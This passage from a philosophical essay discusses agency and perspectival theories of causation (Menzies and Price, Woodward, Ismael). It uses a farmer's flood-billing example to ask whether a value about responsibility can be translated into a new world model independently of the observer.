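Once the billing system has found Ana and Ben in its new model, it still has to find the relation "caused". A model built from fundamental physics may not contain that relation. Bertrand Russell observed that the closest things to causes in physics are laws connecting the state of the whole world at one time to its state at another, and these laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time. *Causation, perspective and agency* recounts Nancy Cartwright's reply that people who choose between actions need causal information to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones.

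If people need causal facts because they act, then acting may be part of what makes a fact causal. "Ana caused the flood" might then be true from one agent's standpoint and false from another's. That could be a problem for the farmer, because the new model might come with a different standpoint from her own.

### Causes as means to an end

In 1993, the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed an agency theory of causation. In their view, one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about the second. Low mercury in a barometer does not cause storms, because nobody could bring on a storm by forcing the mercury down.

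In a later commentary, Price recalls that the theory relied on "agent probabilities", probabilities as the person acting would assess them. In the barometer example, an observer's probability of a storm is 0.8 and the agent probability is 0.24, which is also the figure Pearl's do-operator gives. But Pearl uses a causal model to work out which actions would succeed, whereas Menzies and Price explain causation itself in terms of which actions would succeed.

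Under the definition, opening Ana's gate is not an effective means of flooding the field if Ben's gate is already open, even if her water gets there first. The farmer would still need a theory of actual causation to decide whom to bill in such a case.

Menzies and Price compare causation to colour, giving action the role that vision has in colour. On one common account, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. Redness then involves a human response, but people can still be wrong about which things are red, and a tomato in a dark cellar is still red.

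### Objections to the agency theory

Bringing something about is a way of causing it, so the theory seems circular. Menzies and Price answer that a child can learn what "bringing about" means by pushing a cup off a table, just as a child can learn what "looks red" means from samples, without a definition. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, now prefers not to define causation, but to explain how creatures like us came to think in causal terms. That explanation requires our ancestors to have been agents, but not to have had a concept of agency. This avoids the circle, but it is less useful to the billing system, because a history of how people came to use a word doesn't by itself identify what the word refers to in a new model.

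Another objection is that nobody can manipulate some causes. The movement of continental plates causes earthquakes, but no one can move a plate. Menzies and Price reply that plates share non-causal features with things we can move, and that we extend the idea of a cause to them by analogy.

Woodward doubts this, because small models often behave differently from the real thing. For example, a dam built at one hundredth of full size from the same material carries only about one hundredth of the stress, so it may stand where the real dam would collapse. We seem to need to know which causes are at work before we can tell whether a model resembles its original in the right way. Price responds that Woodward must make the same inference when he says what would happen if somebody moved a tectonic plate. This is a fair reply to a rival, but it doesn't supply the non-causal resemblance that the 1993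 theory needed, and Price can do without that resemblance only because he has given up that theory's definition of causation.

Critics also say that the theory makes causation too human, because it seems to imply that nothing had a cause before there were agents, and that causes would have been different if our abilities had been different. Menzies and Price point out that we don't think sunsets were colourless before anyone could see them. We apply our present standards to the past, and we can do the same with causes. They add that agents with different abilities would still recognise the same causes, because each would reason by analogy from what it can do to what it can't. Only thinkers who couldn't act at all, like the intelligent trees that the philosopher Michael Dummett imagined, would have no concept of a cause.

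A free act can also mislead us about causes. Suppose an experimenter gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because they expect it to work. Patients who take the drug recover more often even when the experimenter freely chooses who takes it, but the drug doesn't cause the recovery. Woodward concludes that the test is whether an act meets his conditions for an intervention, not whether it is free. Price accepts this correction and compares it to learning that a shop's lighting changes how ties look. In both cases, we start by trusting what we see or what follows from our actions, and learn when to revise our conclusions.

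### What a deliberator holds fixed

In *Causal Perspectivalism*, Price (2005) goes further than the 1993 theory. He argues that causal concepts depend on the situation of the agent who uses them, and that another kind of agent could apply the same concepts to the same world differently.

His argument starts from how people deliberate. Some matters are open, because the deliberator can settle them directly or by means of something else, and to intervene is to settle one of these. Everything else is fixed for the purposes of the decision. Anything the deliberator knows, or could find out before choosing, must be fixed, because nobody can treat a fact both as information for a decision and as something the decision will settle. When Ana considers opening her gate, she can take yesterday's rain as given, but not whether she will open the gate.

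For human beings, the past is fixed and part of the future is open. In *How do causes depend on us?*, Ismael (2015) explains that we have memories and records of the past, but not of the future, because of an entropy gradient. Entropy measures, roughly, how many arrangements of a system's particles would look the same to us, and in our part of the universe it increases towards the future. In physics, this gradient is a contingent result of how matter is distributed.

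The basic laws of motion do not favour either direction of time. Suppose a puck slides over frictionless ice at 2 metres per second. Its position in ten seconds will be its present position plus 20 metres, and the equation is just as easy to solve for the present position given the later one. Someone who can place the puck now will still say that its present position causes the later one. Price and Weslake (2008), in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, argue that the most promising explanation of why causes usually come before their effects starts from the asymmetry in human deliberation.

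Price then imagines intelligent beings in a region of the universe where entropy increases in the opposite direction. They remember what we call the future and make decisions about what we call the past. He argues that they would think causes run from our future to our past, and that their perspective would be as valid as ours. If so, the direction of causation depends on perspective, even if no such beings exist.

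To apply this to the farmer's bill, suppose Carl pumps her field dry the morning after the flood. The table lists the events in our order, so someone with the opposite orientation would read the right-hand column from the bottom up.

| Time on our clock | The farmer's description | Description in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m. | Ana opens the gate and water leaves the reservoir | Water returns to the reservoir and Ana shuts the gate |
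| 10 p.m. | The field is under water | The field is under water |
| 8 a.m. | Carl pumps the water into the river | Water comes from the river through Carl's pump onto the field |

In the reversed story, Carl's pump fills the field and Ana's gate drains it. A system that took over the word "cause" from a model built this way might send the bill to Carl. (The story is simplified. A real flood run backwards would depend on countless molecules moving in exactly the right way, and almost any interference would spoil it.)

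Price compares causation to being a foreigner. People on each side of a border call those on the other side foreigners, and neither side is wrong. Foreigners are real, and researchers can count them and map where they live, but whether someone is a foreigner depends on where the speaker belongs.

Price also describes more ordinary differences between points of view, using an example from Woodward. A patient dies for lack of antibiotics. A stranger in a distant city could have brought some, but we don't say that the stranger caused the death, because we don't treat the visit as a serious possibility. Woodward concedes that this introduces a small element of subjectivity. In Price's terms, we treat the stranger's behaviour as fixed, and somebody who treated it as open could reach a different causal judgment. Deciding what is fixed and what is open amounts to choosing the allowed interventions,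 and here that choice is part of the agent's situation.

### Causes without agents

Woodward thinks causal relations would hold even if nobody existed to use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that interventionists understand an intervention as a suitable causal process from outside the system, which need not involve human action. They don't claim to define causation in non-causal terms.

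Woodward says that making causation depend on an agent's point of view suggests a "bizarre and magical way of thinking", as if our ability to move a lever created the connection between the lever and the water. Price replies that his view doesn't imply this, just as the dispositional account of colour doesn't imply that our eyes act on a sunset to make it red. Woodward also asks why we would have evolved to take the trouble to distinguish causes from correlations if the distinction came from us. Price answers that the distinction is useful for the same sort of reason as words such as "here" and "now". A traveller needs to know where "here" is on a map to use it, even though "here" isn't part of the map.

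Price also argues that Woodward's greater objectivity leads to scepticism. We assume that causes come before effects in distant galaxies, where we'll never intervene. If we do so by extending our own standards, the agency theorist can too. If the direction of causation there is a further fact that doesn't depend on our standards, Price doubts that we could know it. In one of his thought experiments, two wormholes lead to a distant region, and matching clocks sent through different wormholes run in opposite directions when they arrive. How we could influence events there would depend on which wormhole we used.

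A realist could answer that this region has no single direction of causation, and that this implies nothing about our own reservoirs. The wormholes show that causal direction may not be defined everywhere. To show that causal direction depends on agents where it is well defined, Price needs his claim that the reversed beings' perspective is equally valid.

DeWitt's *Pragmatist Realism about Causation* (2026) rejects a premise of Price's positive argument and defends a view that draws on Woodward. On this view, human concerns and practices help us identify causes, but the causal relation itself does not depend on any agent's perspective.

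### Ismael's intermediate position

Ismael thinks Price is right about where our concept of causation comes from and Woodward is right about what makes causal claims true. People may first think of aspirin as the pill that cures headaches and later identify it by its chemical composition. The later description refers to the same pills but no longer mentions headaches. In her view, the concept of a cause can likewise develop so that it no longer refers to human action.

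She also finds an ambiguity in Price's view. "Cause" could mean whatever relation guides each agent's decisions, so it would refer to one relation for us and another for the reversed beings. Or it could mean the relation that guides decisions for *us*, wherever we apply the word. In the second case, the reversed beings use the word differently. The distinction is familiar to philosophers from Hilary Putnam's story of a planet where another liquid fills the lakes and quenches thirst. Most people who hear the story say that the liquid isn't water, whatever the planet's inhabitants call it.

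Ismael asked students and friends about the reversed beings, and their answers were divided. She suggests that ordinary usage doesn't settle the question because nobody has ever needed to talk to such beings. Competent speakers know that what counts as "near" depends on where they are, but they don't know of any similar dependence for "cause".

Ismael compares causation to simultaneity. Observers in relative motion can disagree about whether two distant events happen at the same time. Physicists learned this from studying the world, not from analyzing the word "simultaneous". To call a relation frame-dependent in this sense, we must be able to describe what stays the same for all observers and give a rule that recovers the relation once we specify a frame.

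She finds the necessary description in Pearl's work, where variables constrain one another and the modeller gives the model a direction by choosing which of them to set from outside. We usually choose earlier variables because we can act on them, but we can also ask how the past would have to differ if the future did. *Lapsing Quickly into Fatalism* (2021) likewise quotes Pearl's remark that this choice creates the asymmetry between cause and effect. It adds that physicists can't easily dismiss the idea of intervention as merely human, since Einstein used it to state his principle of locality, under which an external influence on one system has no direct influence on another.

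In his commentary, Price argues that Ismael's account is incomplete because, to explain why we can't affect the past, we have to consider how agents are oriented in time as well as the physics. He and Ismael agree that the direction of causation reflects our situation, but they disagree about whether this makes our situation part of what a causal claim means.

### An argument against observer-independent translation

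If Price is right, the farmer's value may have no translation that is the same for everyone. The argument has three premises:

1. Values about responsibility refer to causal facts.
2. Causal facts depend on a deliberator's perspective.
3. The new model may be built from a different perspective than the old one.

The conclusion is that no translation of these values is independent of the observer.

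#### Does responsibility require causal facts?

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) notes that questions about responsibility for actions involve causal relations in particular events. But not every rule about who pays involves such relations. A village could decide that the keeper of a gate pays for any flood, whoever opened the gate. That value refers to an office and a flood, so it may translate without any causal facts.

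The farmer could try to avoid causal language too, by billing whoever had a hand on the lever in the minute before the water began to run. This would usually give the right bill, but not if the dam had burst at that moment or if Ben had grabbed the lever to keep the gate shut. She could add a clause for each exception, but she would need the causal judgment she was trying to replace in order to know which clauses to add. Her value therefore depends on causal facts, although some other values about payment don't.

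#### Do causal facts depend on a perspective?

Most philosophers of causation would reject this premise as it stands. Jovanović and Lazarević (2025) write in *How Causal Realism Survived Russell's Attack* that the predominant view is still that causation is real and mind-independent. The view's popularity doesn't settle the matter, but Ismael and DeWitt give a good reason to doubt the premise. Our situation may explain why we pay attention to one relation and not another, but it doesn't follow that our situation determines whether Ana's act stands in that relation to the flood.

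Even on Price's view, many facts don't depend on the agent's point of view. The farmer and a reversed being could agree that the lever moved, that water passed between the reservoir and the field, and which laws the water followed. Neither could make Ana innocent by believing that she was. The premise survives only as the claim that which relation counts as causation depends on the agent who asks. A system that searches a model for "the" causal relation could therefore fail if it has no information about whose concept it is translating.

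#### Could the new model have another perspective?

A billing system is unlikely to have the reversed orientation in time. *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* (2022) argues that an agent can choose between large-scale futures only because of an entropy gradient, and that any agent that chooses must turn free energy into heat. A computer that keeps records and sends bills in the farmer's village depends on the same gradient as she does. It also can't choose its orientation. *A Neglected Route to Realism About Quantum Mechanics* points out that no agent can, which helps to explain why the direction of causation seems so objective to agents.

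A system doesn't have to resemble a human to share our perspective on causation. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020) describes a simple machine that acts at random and mechanically learns how its movements affect what its sensors detect. All agents that share our orientation can agree about the direction of causation here and treat it as an objective fact for every practical purpose.

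A new model may not include the perspective of an agent deciding what to do. If it consists only of equations that run equally well in both directions, the system using it has to supply the direction of causation. Reducing the model to its smallest predictive states doesn't avoid this, because prediction also has a direction. Suppose a gate can be shut, half open or wide open, and the chance that a field floods is 0, 1/2 or 1 respectively. Predicting the field from the gate takes three states, because each position gives a different chance of flooding, but inferring the gate's position from the field takes only two, flooded and dry. The smallest model therefore depends on which variable we predict from, even though the joint probabilities are the same.

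A system can also share the farmer's orientation in time but differ from her about which possibilities are open. Suppose a neighbour 50 miles away owns a pump that could have kept her field dry. She never saw his arrival as a serious possibility, so she never thought of his absence as a cause of the flood. A system that can summon any pump in the county within minutes might count both his absence and its own failure to call him as causes. This difference could change the bill, and it is much more likely than a reversal of time.

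#### Stating the perspective

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the perspective had to remain unstated. The system can translate "Ana caused the flood" as "Ana caused the flood relative to deliberators like the farmer". A reversed being could then use the farmer's standard and bill Ana instead of Carl, much as a physicist can convert a speed measured from another platform.

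This translation requires more than swapping the words "cause" and "effect". In the barometer example, air pressure influences both the mercury and the storm. If we reverse the arrows, the mercury and the storm become independent inputs that jointly determine the pressure. Low mercury and a storm would then coincide on 4.8 per cent of days (0.2 × 0.24), but they actually coincide on 16 per cent. As Ismael notes, we can't recover causal models from physics just by choosing a direction in time. A new model must therefore keep enough of the underlying regularities for the system to work out what the farmer would call a cause.

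The system can add the perspective to her value without first deciding which account of "cause" is right. On Ismael's reading, the addition doesn't change her value, even though she never meant to say anything about deliberators. It only makes explicit how her word got its reference, so every bill stays the same. If "cause" instead means whatever guides each agent's decisions, its reference would shift when the system began to use the word, and the addition prevents her value from changing.

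The statement should include a time. Ismael observes that a person's viewpoint changes as events once in her power become fixed. By the morning after the flood, Ana's act is fixed, which is why an interventional partition drawn at that point merged it with Ben's. The farmer's question makes sense from a standpoint before Ana acted, when she could still open the gate or leave it shut, even though the system answers it later.

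Once the perspective is stated this way, two systems that agree about how the world behaves, including the relevant counterfactuals, can agree about whether Ana's act was a cause under a given definition. The result still depends on a perspective, so it isn't a canonical target in the original sense. But the direction of time adds only a choice between two options, and every agent likely to read the farmer's instructions will choose the same one.

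The range of open possibilities is harder to state, because her past decisions may not reveal it. Suppose she has never billed the neighbour with the pump. She may have thought he was too far away to help, or she may believe that people owe nothing for floods they merely failed to prevent. Both explanations fit every bill she has sent. But if the system can telephone him before the water arrives and he refuses to come, whether she would want him billed depends on which explanation is right.
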